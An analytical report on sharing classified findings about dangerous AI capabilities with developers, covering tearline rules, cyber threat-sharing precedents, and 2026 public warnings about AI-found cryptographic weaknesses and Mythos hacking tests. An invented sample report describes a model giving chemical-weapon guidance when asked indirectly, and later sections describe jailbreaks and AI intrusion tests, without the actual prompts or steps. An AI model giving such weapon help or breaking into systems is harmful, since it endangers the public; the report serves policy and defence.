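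A report with several originators can take more work. If a terrorism threat involves especially sensitive sources, an agency can ask the National Counterterrorism Center to call a meeting of everyone with a stake in the report. They agree on the tearline's wording and a plan for sending it out. An agency might want such a meeting for a terrorism-related AI finding that combined an informant's account, an intercepted message and a model test.

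The originator may refuse a request, but it must explain why within the same deadlines. The requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency or a senior deputy. If the agencies still disagree, the head of either can take the dispute to the DNI. The directive sets no deadline for either stage, so a dispute could easily take longer than the seven days allowed for the original request.

A requester could instead seek permission to share an ORCON report itself. Under ODNI's guidance, the originator must review such a request within three days and should generally decide within seven. The originator must give written reasons for a refusal, and the requester can ultimately appeal to the DNI. Readers outside the intelligence agencies can receive the report if they meet the usual conditions for seeing classified information. They must also get the originator's permission before taking "investigative,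 operational, or legal action" based on it. A cleared employee at a developer should ask whether changing a model's safeguards counts as operational action.

### Why a developer cannot ask for itself

Directive 209 gives developers and universities no right to request a tearline, receive an answer or appeal a refusal. An intelligence agency has to make the request and name them as intended recipients. Even CAISI would probably have to go through an intelligence agency, although it is part of the government and tests models itself.

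The directive does anticipate some readers outside the federal government. Agencies are to write tearlines about domestic threats to support bodies with legal authority to act on the information, including by passing it to "non-Federal entities". The FBI and Homeland Security's intelligence office must send tearlines about weapons of mass destruction to state, local and tribal police and other emergency responders. An AI company could qualify as a non-Federal entity, but nobody has a specific duty to send it anything. Under Directive 208, agencies "should" share analytic products with private companies when law and policy authorise it, but the agencies still have to initiate the sharing.

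A developer's best way to get a tearline is probably through a cleared employee who has read the original report or knows an official who has. That employee could explain to Homeland Security why the company needs the information and suggest wording for the request. The employee must keep any notes that draw on the classified report on secure systems. A university laboratory with no cleared staff would depend on an official thinking of it.

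A request for a tearline that will go to a foreign government must also comply with the rules on disclosing intelligence abroad. For example, an agency that wanted Britain's AI Security Institute to read a Secret tearline would have to approve the release and mark the text as releasable to Britain.

### An invented report in three versions

The following report is invented, including the model, the group and all the numbers. An intelligence agency has tested a commercial chatbot, Model M, and has an informant inside a foreign group. The agency combines what it knows in one Top Secret report marked ORCON and puts the technical details in three annexes.

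> (a) Secret. Model M gave our testers correct guidance on the step in Annex A, where novices usually fail when making a chemical weapon. Nine of twelve untrained testers got past the step with the model's help, compared with two of twelve without it. We judge with moderate confidence that other untrained people would get similar help.
>
> (b) Top Secret. A member of a foreign group told us in June that the group had failed at this step three times.
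>
> (c) Secret. The model refused direct requests but helped when testers asked in the way described in Annex B.
>
> (d) Secret. The filter in Annex C blocked requests made that way in all 40 repeat tests.

Downgrading the whole report would let more people read about the informant, so the agency instead writes a Secret tearline, which is loosely called a "downgraded report."

> (Secret) Model M gave government testers correct guidance on the step described in Annex A, where novices usually fail when making a chemical weapon. Nine of twelve untrained testers got past the step with the model's help, compared with two of twelve without it. We judge with moderate confidence that other untrained people would get similar help. At least one foreign group has tried and failed to make a chemical weapon. Model M refused direct requests but helped when testers asked in the way described in Annex B.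 The filter described in Annex C blocked such requests in all 40 repeat tests.

Most of the cuts are in part (b), where the details could expose the informant. The writer removes the number of failures, the step, the month and any sign that the information came from a member. The exclusion for details that identify a source covers all of these. The writer also changes "our testers" to "government testers", which hides the agency that wrote the report.

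Parts (a), (c) and (d) stay almost the same because they came from the agency's own tests and involved no informant. They were already portion-marked as only Secret. The agency can probably drop the ORCON marking too, since it should not use ORCON when the classification level gives enough protection. A cleared engineer at Model M's developer could now read everything needed to repeat the test. The agency writes another version for uncleared colleagues.

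> Unclassified. Government testers found that an AI model gave correct guidance on part of making a chemical weapon. We judge with moderate confidence that it could help untrained people. A filter blocked this guidance in repeat tests.

The writer has removed Model M's name so that an attacker won't learn which product to try, and the step so that the attacker won't learn what to ask about. Leaving out the test numbers is more debatable. A developer could use them to see how much the model helped, and they contain no instructions, but they might also reveal the model's value to a group still deciding whether to use one.

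The tearline omits part (b) entirely. Even a vague sentence could warn a group with a failing weapons programme that someone was watching it, and an engineer can repair a filter without knowing about the group. But the omission also keeps readers from learning that anyone has been trying to make such a weapon. The choice would be different if the informant had also said that the group planned to attack a particular American city. If analysts had not yet evaluated that threat, the agency would have to issue an unclassified tearline about it, probably labelled "potentially credible".

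The writer removes part (c) because anyone could copy the way of asking it describes. None of the source-related exclusions covers it, but it is still Secret and so cannot appear in an unclassified text. The writer also leaves out the fact that direct requests failed, since this would suggest to an attacker that indirect ones might work. From part (d), the writer keeps the finding that a filter can stop the help but omits the description of the filter, which might reveal what it would miss. An official with the proper authority must still confirm that the three remaining sentences do not need classification. Even if they are safe to release, an engineer may not be able to do much with them.

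Homeland Security's intelligence office now asks for a more useful unclassified version. The office names Model M's developer, two other developers and a university laboratory as recipients, and states that they will use the text to test their filters. The request is routine because the group is still stuck and no attack appears imminent. The office proposes adding Model M's name, the test numbers and whether the filter screens users' requests or the model's answers.

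Four days later the agency approves the numbers and the detail about the filter. It refuses to name the model in a text for all four recipients, saying the name would probably spread. It offers a separate tearline that names the model and goes only to Model M's developer, although this text would also be unclassified, so the classification rules would not stop the developer from forwarding it. Homeland Security can accept the offer or appeal to the agency's head, and its intelligence chief can take the dispute to the DNI. The other two developers and the university cannot appeal and may not know that anyone made a request on their behalf.

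## Getting classified threat information to people without clearances

For more than twenty years, banks, hospitals and power companies have been in much the same position as those developers. Hackers working for foreign governments attack their networks, American intelligence agencies often know something about the hackers, and few of the people defending the networks hold clearances. The government has set up several ways to get information to these defenders, and auditors have examined some of them repeatedly. There is no comparable record yet for sharing AI findings.

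### Warning a named target

President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2013), in February 2013. Section 4 told three officials, including the Director of National Intelligence, to ensure "the timely production of unclassified reports" on cyber threats to specific targets. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security had to set up a process for getting each report to the target rapidly and tracking what happened to it. For example, if the NSA read in an intercepted message that hackers had broken into a hospital in Ohio, the government could send the hospital a short notice of the intrusion and which server to check, without revealing the message.

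An agency writing a tearline under Directive 209 starts with a classified report and works out how much of it other people can see. A notice under the 2013 order is probably easier to write, because the agency starts with the company that has to act and needs to include only what that company can use.

The order sets no deadline, but agencies can send notices quickly. In 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of Homeland Security that is separate from CAISI, sent about 1,200 warnings to organisations that ransomware gangs appeared to have broken into. The victims often had only hours or days before the gang locked their files. Many of the tips came from private researchers, so CISA had nothing to declassify in those cases.

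This route works only if the government knows who the target is, and it can fail if the target doubts the warning. In September 2015 an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee to say that hackers linked to Russia had compromised at least one of its computers. The technician who took the call could not tell whether the caller worked for the FBI. He searched the network briefly, found nothing and did not return several later calls. The committee did not confirm the intrusion until the following spring.

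### Public advisories and closed groups

When a threat has thousands of possible targets, the FBI, the NSA and CISA often publish a joint advisory, sometimes with allied governments. Anyone can read it, including university researchers, foreign engineers and the hackers. In May 2023, the American agencies and four allies described how a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon hid inside critical infrastructure by using administrative tools already installed on its victims' computers. There was little malicious software to search for, so the agencies listed commands the hackers had typed and warned that ordinary administrators might type some of them too.

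An advisory can take weeks or months to publish, since each agency has to agree to the text and someone has to declassify anything that came from a secret source. By then the hackers may have changed their methods. If they haven't, they can learn from the advisory which ones to change.

Closed groups can move faster and share more sensitive material. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, whose members warn one another and receive warnings from the government. Nine of the 14 federal agencies GAO examined in a 2023 audit used such centres, according to MSSP Alert's *GAO Warns Information Sharing Needed to Defend Critical Infrastructure from Cyber Attackers*. Members commonly mark what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams.

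| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as other banks, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

Recipients of a TLP:RED warning don't need clearances, and the protocol has no citizenship requirement, though export controls still apply. A warning emailed to the group can arrive within minutes.

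The labels depend on trust because they have no legal force of their own. A member who forwards a TLP:AMBER warning to a friend mainly risks losing access to future warnings. The labels do not override classification, so an agency still has to write an unclassified version of a secret report before it can send anything to uncleared bankers, even under TLP:RED. Companies outside the group get nothing unless someone passes on a version marked for wider release.

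### Clearances and one-time briefings

The government can also clear company staff to read the secret report itself. The 2013 order told Homeland Security to speed up clearances for people who work at critical infrastructure companies. The department authorised 256 clearances for its private partners in 2023 and 396 in 2024, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews of seven departments and agencies. The FBI's figures were 12 and 19, and seven of the 19 people were still under investigation. Defense, Commerce and the Treasury authorised none for this purpose.

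The FBI sometimes gives company staff short-term access to classified information after an abbreviated background check. In 2013 it gave bank security officers one-day clearances and invited them to more than 40 of its field offices for a classified video conference about hackers who had been overwhelming banks' websites with traffic. The officers learned who was behind the attacks but could not tell uncleared colleagues, so such a briefing is most useful to someone senior enough to order a change without explaining it.

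Homeland Security's Enhanced Cybersecurity Services programme also let companies benefit from classified information without seeing it. The government gave classified technical details to approved security providers, which could use them to filter customers' traffic for malicious addresses. The 2013 order expanded the programme to every critical infrastructure sector.

CISA closed it in December 2023, along with a similar system that protected federal agencies. According to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, CISA had decided that any assumed successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff for handling classified indicators. CISA shared no classified indicators in 2024. The review gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether the indicators stopped few attacks or were too expensive to handle.

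### The 2015 act and whether it is still in force

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of December 2015 required agencies to write procedures for sharing classified and unclassified information about cyber threats. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious address or a method of defeating a security control, and "defensive measures", such as a firewall rule that blocks an attack. Sharing is voluntary. Companies must remove personal details unrelated to the threat before sharing, and those that follow the act's procedures are protected from some lawsuits. The act also applies to universities.

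The fastest route under the act is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that CISA runs. A participant's computer sends an unclassified indicator to CISA's system, which can pass it to other participants in near real time without anyone having to read it first.

At the start of December 2026, the act was in force only through 11 December. It had already lapsed twice, during the autumn 2025 government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension came with a temporary spending law, and Congress had not agreed on another by 1 December, as IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported.

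A longer renewal has support from industry and both parties. The House passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

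If the act lapses, companies will lose legal protection for anything they share afterwards, though not for what they shared before. The government could still send information to them. In a 2025 response that CyberScoop quoted, CISA's acting director wrote that the agency could run the automated service without the act if it had the money. A lapse would therefore probably reduce companies' reports of attacks more than agencies' warnings to companies. But fewer reports could also lead to fewer warnings, because many warnings begin with another victim's report. In July business groups told House leaders that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws in the age of AI, depended on the act's protections.

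### What the auditors found

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the act had improved sharing between the government and those outside it. Homeland Security received about 1.05 million indicators and defensive measures through the automated service in 2023 and 10.28 million in 2024, according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The Energy Department's total rose by about half, to 274,972, the Justice Department's fell by a third, to 123,172, and the Commerce Department did not keep a count.

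The tenfold rise at Homeland Security is less impressive because it followed a steep fall. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the service fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns. If one agency can change the totals that much, they are a poor guide to how well informed defenders are in general.

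The inspectors general found that agencies had classified their indicators properly in 2023 and 2024, and had generally shared them in a timely and adequate manner. The agencies' own complaints in the same review give a worse picture:

- The Treasury's security centre received some information from CISA weeks or months after the hackers had been active.
- The Treasury also said that other agencies' information usually arrived classified, which made it much harder to use. When an agency did declassify something, it often sent no context with it.
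- Commerce could not tell whether many of the indicators from the automated service were still relevant.
- Commerce and the Justice Department had no way to move indicators from classified systems to the unclassified ones that needed protecting.
- Parts of the Defense Department sometimes waited weeks for enough detail to act.
- The Energy Department's industry partners were tired of receiving so many indicators.

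These complaints don't necessarily contradict the finding that agencies classified properly, because an official can follow the classification guide and still produce a report that the people running a network cannot use. CISA has since added a score to each indicator so recipients can decide which to trust, and the Treasury has asked for more reports to be declassified.

Most of the complaints came from federal departments, which have cleared staff and secure networks. The review did not survey companies in the same way, but a small water utility would presumably find an unexplained address even harder to use. Some companies told the Justice Department that they also held back information because they feared trouble with regulators or antitrust law, although the act gives them some protection from both.

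None of this measures whether sharing stops attacks. In 2023 GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, choose ways to measure the results of its sharing initiatives. The office agreed that such measures were missing but disagreed with the recommendation. GAO also asked CISA to assess whether the mix of central and industry-specific sharing was the best one. GAO's audit covered 21 organisations, including 14 federal agencies that together used 11 methods of sharing.

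### GRIZZLY STEPPE: addresses without context

On 29 December 2016 the Obama administration expelled 35 Russian officials over interference in that year's presidential election. The same day Homeland Security and the FBI published a 13-page report on Russian hacking, which they called GRIZZLY STEPPE. The report came with files of technical indicators, including 876 internet addresses. The White House described the release as declassified technical information.

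Administrators could load the addresses into their security software and search for connections to them. The agencies encouraged this, but warned that some of the traffic might be legitimate. They did not say when the hackers had used each address, what they had used it for, or how confident the agencies were that it still mattered, so an administrator who found a match had little to help decide whether the connection involved a Russian spy.

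Burlington Electric, a Vermont utility, searched its computers and found a match on a laptop that was not connected to its grid control systems. It reported the match to the government. On 30 December the *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid through the utility, and Vermont's governor condemned Vladimir Putin. The newspaper soon corrected the story. An employee had apparently set off the alert by checking a Yahoo email account, and officials said the same IP address appeared in ordinary traffic elsewhere.

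Security specialists were unimpressed by the report. Wordfence, a company that protects websites, found that about 15 per cent of the addresses were exit points for Tor, a network that anyone can use to browse anonymously. It also matched the report's malware sample to an old version of a freely available tool. Robert M. Lee, founder of the industrial security company Dragos, complained that the report mixed the names of hacking groups with the names of their software in a single list. He also wanted to know which information was newly declassified and which had come from private companies, which would have helped defenders judge how much to trust each item.

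Some of the missing context might have exposed how the agencies had tracked the hackers, but much of it probably wouldn't have. A note that an address belonged to Tor, or that the hackers had last used it in 2015, would have revealed very little to Russia and saved administrators a good deal of work. In February 2017, Homeland Security published a longer analysis that arranged the evidence by the stages of an attack and added better ways to detect the malicious software.

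### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

Five years later the American government did almost the reverse, publishing its conclusions and holding back most of the evidence. In early December 2021 officials gave reporters an unclassified document with satellite photographs and an estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 3 February 2022 they said that Russia had planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with actors and corpses, as an excuse to invade. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack, and Russia invaded six days later.

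Recipients could act on these judgments. Allies prepared evacuation routes, and companies looked for alternative suppliers and worked together on cyber defences, according to *Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024). CISA told American organisations to strengthen their defences, although it knew of no specific threat to them. Before moving its staff, a company with an office in Kyiv needed to know that the danger was serious and roughly when it would come, but not how the CIA had learned of Putin's plans.

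Pfaff and Ripley work for the intelligence community's university and for ODNI, and they want agencies to disclose more. Their account doesn't show how much of this preparation came from the disclosures and how much from the visible Russian troops. Even so, the photographs helped make the warnings credible, because commercial satellites and videos of military trains let outsiders check part of the story, though not what Putin had decided.

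When the State Department's spokesman said Russia was planning a fake video, an Associated Press reporter asked for evidence, and the spokesman replied that his statement was the declassified information. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that the warnings were causing panic and hurting the economy. Some European governments were also sceptical, partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003. People had to decide whether to believe the main warning before the invasion proved it right.

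The disclosures also risked exposing sources. Former intelligence officials quoted by Pfaff and Ripley warned that an adversary can sometimes trace a disclosure to its source, then arrest the person or feed false information through the same channel. Pfaff and Ripley suggest releasing key judgments without the raw reports behind them, choosing judgments that analysts hold with high confidence, and including the important caveats. In 2022, American officials largely withheld the raw reports and released only judgments, but the public does not know whether Russia found any sources anyway.

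### What carries over to AI

Direct warnings to a named target should work fairly well for AI, because only a few companies train the most capable models. If an agency finds that a model gives dangerous help, it knows which company to call. The company would need a contact who can verify the caller's identity and knows which engineers to alert. The Democratic National Committee had no such contact in 2015.

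An agency that sends only fragments could repeat the problem with GRIZZLY STEPPE, whose list of addresses left administrators struggling to tell real threats from ordinary use. Suppose the agency gives a developer a list of chemical names that terrorists have typed into chatbots, without saying which questions were dangerous. If the developer blocked the names, its filter would also refuse students and farmers who use the same chemicals.

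The warnings about Ukraine are a better precedent for a broad decision. If an agency told a developer with high confidence that its unreleased model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, the developer could delay the release or limit biology questions to vetted customers without knowing the details. It would still want some way to check the claim, because a delay could cost a lot of money. If the agency at least named the area of biology, the developer could run its own tests.

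Repairing the model is harder. An engineer can block a malicious address at the firewall without knowing who uses it or why. Developers can act on a few AI findings in the same way. If an agency identifies a terrorist's account, the developer can close it without learning anything about the weapon. The developer can also block the exact wording of a known jailbreak.

Hackers can get round a blocked address by renting another one, and a terrorist can open a new account or reword the jailbreak. In 2013 the security researcher David Bianco ranked indicators of hacking by how much trouble blocking them causes attackers, with addresses near the bottom and the attackers' habitual methods at the top. But to block a method, defenders have to understand it, as the administrators searching for Volt Typhoon's commands did.

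Engineers usually can't stop a dangerous model capability by blocking a single address or file, because the model can give the same help in response to thousands of differently worded questions, and the knowledge involved often has legitimate uses. They have to know roughly what the model helps with, how much it helps, and under what conditions before they can train it to refuse or build a filter that catches rewordings.

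The existing legal protections don't fit well either. The 2015 act defines a cybersecurity threat as an unauthorised effort to harm the security of an information system or the information in it. A jailbreak that gets a model to write malicious software might well meet that definition, but a model's correct answer about a nerve agent probably would not, since it endangers people, not computers. Two developers sharing information about such an answer could not count on the act's protection, even if Congress renews it.

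The old routes can help most with computer intrusion. If a model finds a flaw in an industrial controller, an agency can privately tell the manufacturer, which can write a patch before anyone publishes an advisory. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends using the models themselves to find such flaws and help write the patches. But a patch fixes only the controller, and the model can still find other flaws. An agency that wants the model's developer to address this has to explain what the model can do.

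## What the public AI warnings of 2026 said and left out

AI companies had privately told US officials about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Officials wanted a great many organisations to replace that cryptography, but did not want to teach anyone how to break it. On 2 December 2026 the government published a warning, a reassurance and detailed instructions, but withheld the AI finding itself.

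Nobody has shown that this or any other public AI warning of 2026 was a tearline. An agency would have to confirm that it had taken the text from a longer classified report, and none appears to have done so. The warnings are still the best evidence of what officials will release about a dangerous capability.

### "Significant", but not "immediate and widespread"

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that anyone may be watching. To do this, they rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest methods, relies on how hard it is to find two large prime numbers when only their product is public. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer adds a point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes the result, and an eavesdropper would have to work out that number. Both methods can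 also produce digital signatures, which show that a website or software update is genuine. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so governments were already moving to "post-quantum" methods designed to resist one.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's press release, which said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency called these discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat". The release addressed the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which include military command networks and systems that hold classified data.

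The same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, this one for a general audience. It began with several paragraphs about American leadership in "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. The three agencies said they had consulted the companies and currently assessed that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

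The two texts are compatible, because a threat can be significant without being both immediate and widespread. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) suggested in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that an attack might be barely practical and so expensive that few organisations could run it. Alternatively, the weakness might be impossible to exploit today but likely to get worse. The agencies' wording is consistent with either explanation.

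British officials went further the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists there was "no immediate threat". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security", which suggests he was more worried about foreign governments.

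### The missing numbers

The American agencies did not say which algorithms the discoveries affected, how much security margin those algorithms had lost, or what an attack would cost. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Ryan Hurst, 2026) listed these omissions on the day of the warning.

The margin matters because a "weakness" in cryptography can be almost harmless or disastrous. For the common 256-bit elliptic curves, the best publicly known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A new method that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster but still far too slow to use. One that needed 2⁷⁰ steps would probably be within reach of a well-funded government. An agency could truthfully say that either method affected the security of cryptography in use.

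Cryptographers looked for the missing details in the technical advisory that the NSA published with its press release. The advisory told operators to record any algorithm that was on neither the NSA's current approved list nor the previous one. Its examples included every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but did not include RSA. Operators were therefore to look for P-256 and Curve25519, the 256-bit curves behind most connections that have not yet moved to post-quantum methods. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than anyone had thought. He also inferred that the attack ran on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would pose little threat without better quantum computers.

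Hurst was less confident about what the same list implied. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected those choices even without a new attack. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also notes that the guidance does not say anyone has broken or weakened the listed algorithms, none of which the NSA had approved for national security systems anyway.

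Hurst has the better argument about the list, since the NSA could have written the same list even if there had been no discovery. Valsorda has some support from a footnote in which the NSA accepts 2,048-bit RSA, which is below its previous minimum, in certain older systems. That could mean the agency is less worried about RSA than about the smaller curves, but it could also mean that some old equipment supports nothing better.

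Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, knew more than either of them. He wrote that his company had received a briefing on "something", that it was "a big deal", and that he could not yet give all the details. He told people to assume the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to the posts Tsai collected. He may have been revealing the scope of the discovery or giving the standard advice, since quantum computers threaten both methods.

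### Anthropic's lattice papers

Many readers also had trouble working out which discovery the NSA meant. On 30 November, two days before the warning, Anthropic had published research on lattice cryptography. It said it had used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack on the underlying mathematics. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case with hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers believe that certain problems about finding points in such a grid are hard even for quantum computers. The two main American post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on problems of this kind.

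Anthropic showed this finding to the US government and to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group, then published it for anyone to check. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type that the standards use. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the review group agreed that the attack fell far short of compromising the standards and recommended their highest security settings. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's NCSC told organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

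The lattice papers gave people a slight reason to doubt the new standards, while the undisclosed discovery was a reason to adopt them faster. An organisation that confused the two findings and thought the NSA was worried about lattices might well have postponed the upgrade the NSA wanted.

On 2 December Hurst still called it an open question whether the lattice result had prompted the agencies' statement. That day an unnamed US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the warning concerned a different cryptographic discovery, but would not say which companies had made it, according to the newspaper's story, carried by the Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Whitehouse confirmed on 3 December that the two were separate and said that the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark". The NSA could have prevented the confusion with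 one sentence in its press release, which would have revealed very little because the agency was already telling everyone to adopt the lattice-based standards.

### Where the discovery came from

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves as the companies that had found the weaknesses. Their researchers had found them separately in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so no vendor can fix them with a small software patch. They do not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies confirmed that the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said only that the weaknesses affect "some of the cryptography that protects the internet".

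The warning therefore rested mainly on company disclosures, and the discovery did not require espionage or government research. By 5 December the public knew the source of the finding but not its substance, which is close to the reverse of a tearline.

Some of the information traveled through secret channels. Whitehouse said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner that way, and that questions about why the details were not public were "for NSA". The NSA may have written its own assessment and classified it, or it may have sent sensitive but unclassified information over a secure line. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. It is unclear whether the companies could have published over the NSA's objections, which depends partly on any nondisclosure terms they had accepted.

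The NSA may have tried to limit the research as well. The *New York Times* reported that in the weeks before the warning, the agency had asked both companies to pause work on cryptography and to confine any future work to a small team coordinating with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). By 4 December neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. In their statement the next day, the companies defended such testing, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Two of them had found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third might soon do the same.

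AI safety researchers learned less from the episode than cryptographers did. The agencies said the latest models could solve previously unsolved mathematical problems, but they did not say how many attempts a discovery took or how much of the work human mathematicians did. A model that finds a weakness after one general instruction poses a very different risk from one that fills in the last step for an expert.

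### Detailed instructions, but no agreed deadline

The NSA's advisory was much more specific, setting out six steps for national security systems and defence contractors. Operators were first to find out where they used cryptography. They were then to set up new authorities to issue digital certificates, reissue their certificates and sign their software again with post-quantum methods. They were also to install vendors' updates, and to isolate and monitor any system they could not upgrade.

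The NSA said one of the quickest improvements was to move servers to TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol that secures web connections. TLS 1.3 supports "hybrid" key exchange, in which two computers combine a conventional key with a post-quantum one, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. Valsorda pointed out that the NSA had previously recommended against hybrids, and took the change as a sign of how much of a hurry the agency was in.

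An administrator can follow all of this without knowing anything about the discovery, because a replacement for the old cryptography already exists. The harder decision is how quickly to pay for it, and the public had several answers to choose from:

- The NSA wanted national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the change.
- An executive order from June gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems, 2031 for signatures in those systems and 2035 for everything else.
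- The NCSC kept its target of moving the highest-priority British systems by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that its deadlines "aren't optional".
- Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

A hospital administrator should probably give the most weight to the companies' date, because Anthropic and OpenAI know what they found and are spending their own money in response. A small hospital does not need to match them, since they are unusually attractive targets and have plenty of engineers. But their haste suggests that they think the weaknesses matter in practice.

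A simpler reason for the NSA's urgency may be that governments are slow to change their systems. Hurst gave the example of DNSSEC, a way of authenticating internet addresses. The White House told agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and scans can still find federal domains without it nearly 17 years later. Delay is also risky before any attack becomes practical, because a foreign intelligence service can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Philip Reiner, who heads the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that data already stolen by adversaries was now on "an even tighter clock" (*NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

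Outsiders could not check the discovery, so they had mostly indirect reasons to believe in it. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the government's call late on 2 December, although two of them had made the discoveries. Whitehouse called the discovery "new" and "valid". The cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". These endorsements are good evidence that something serious happened, but they do not help anyone estimate its size.

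### The year's other warnings

Senator Warner's remark that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems is the clearest example of a public claim that rests on classified work. It is also one of the hardest to interpret, because neither Warner nor the unnamed official who gave a more careful account explained what access the model started with. Breaking in from the open internet would be far more remarkable than finding flaws with an administrator's account and the software's source code. The NSA could have specified the access in a short unclassified text without naming any system.

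The order of 12 June against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had far larger immediate consequences, and the government explained it even less. If the order was based on the reported tip from Amazon and other companies, it too rested on company disclosures, but the government may also have had its own intelligence. The companies in December understood the finding at least as well as the government did, whereas in June the government told Anthropic to act without explaining what was wrong, even though only Anthropic could repair the model.

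Ten days later the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement. The NSA posted the statement's opening, which says that AI "is rapidly transforming cyber risk" and calls for swift action. The opening might persuade a chief executive to approve a larger security budget, but it contains no claim that an engineer could test. The agencies may have had classified reports in mind, though by June plenty of public evidence supported the same conclusion.

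On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that companies based in China were conducting "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which can cheaply transfer some of the other model's abilities. The advisory concerns copying, not a newly discovered danger, and much of the evidence for copying is in the developers' customer records. In February Anthropic had publicly accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The agencies may have added intelligence to company reports like Anthropic's, but the public cannot tell how much.

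GAO covertly tested four chatbots without relying on intelligence or company disclosures, so it could describe how its investigators ran the tests, though it withheld the prompts.

### The British test of Mythos

The UK AI Security Institute published much more about an early version of Mythos, called Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text to prove it got in. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

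The institute's second test used a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with a network scan, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The institute also said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, because the test network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment.

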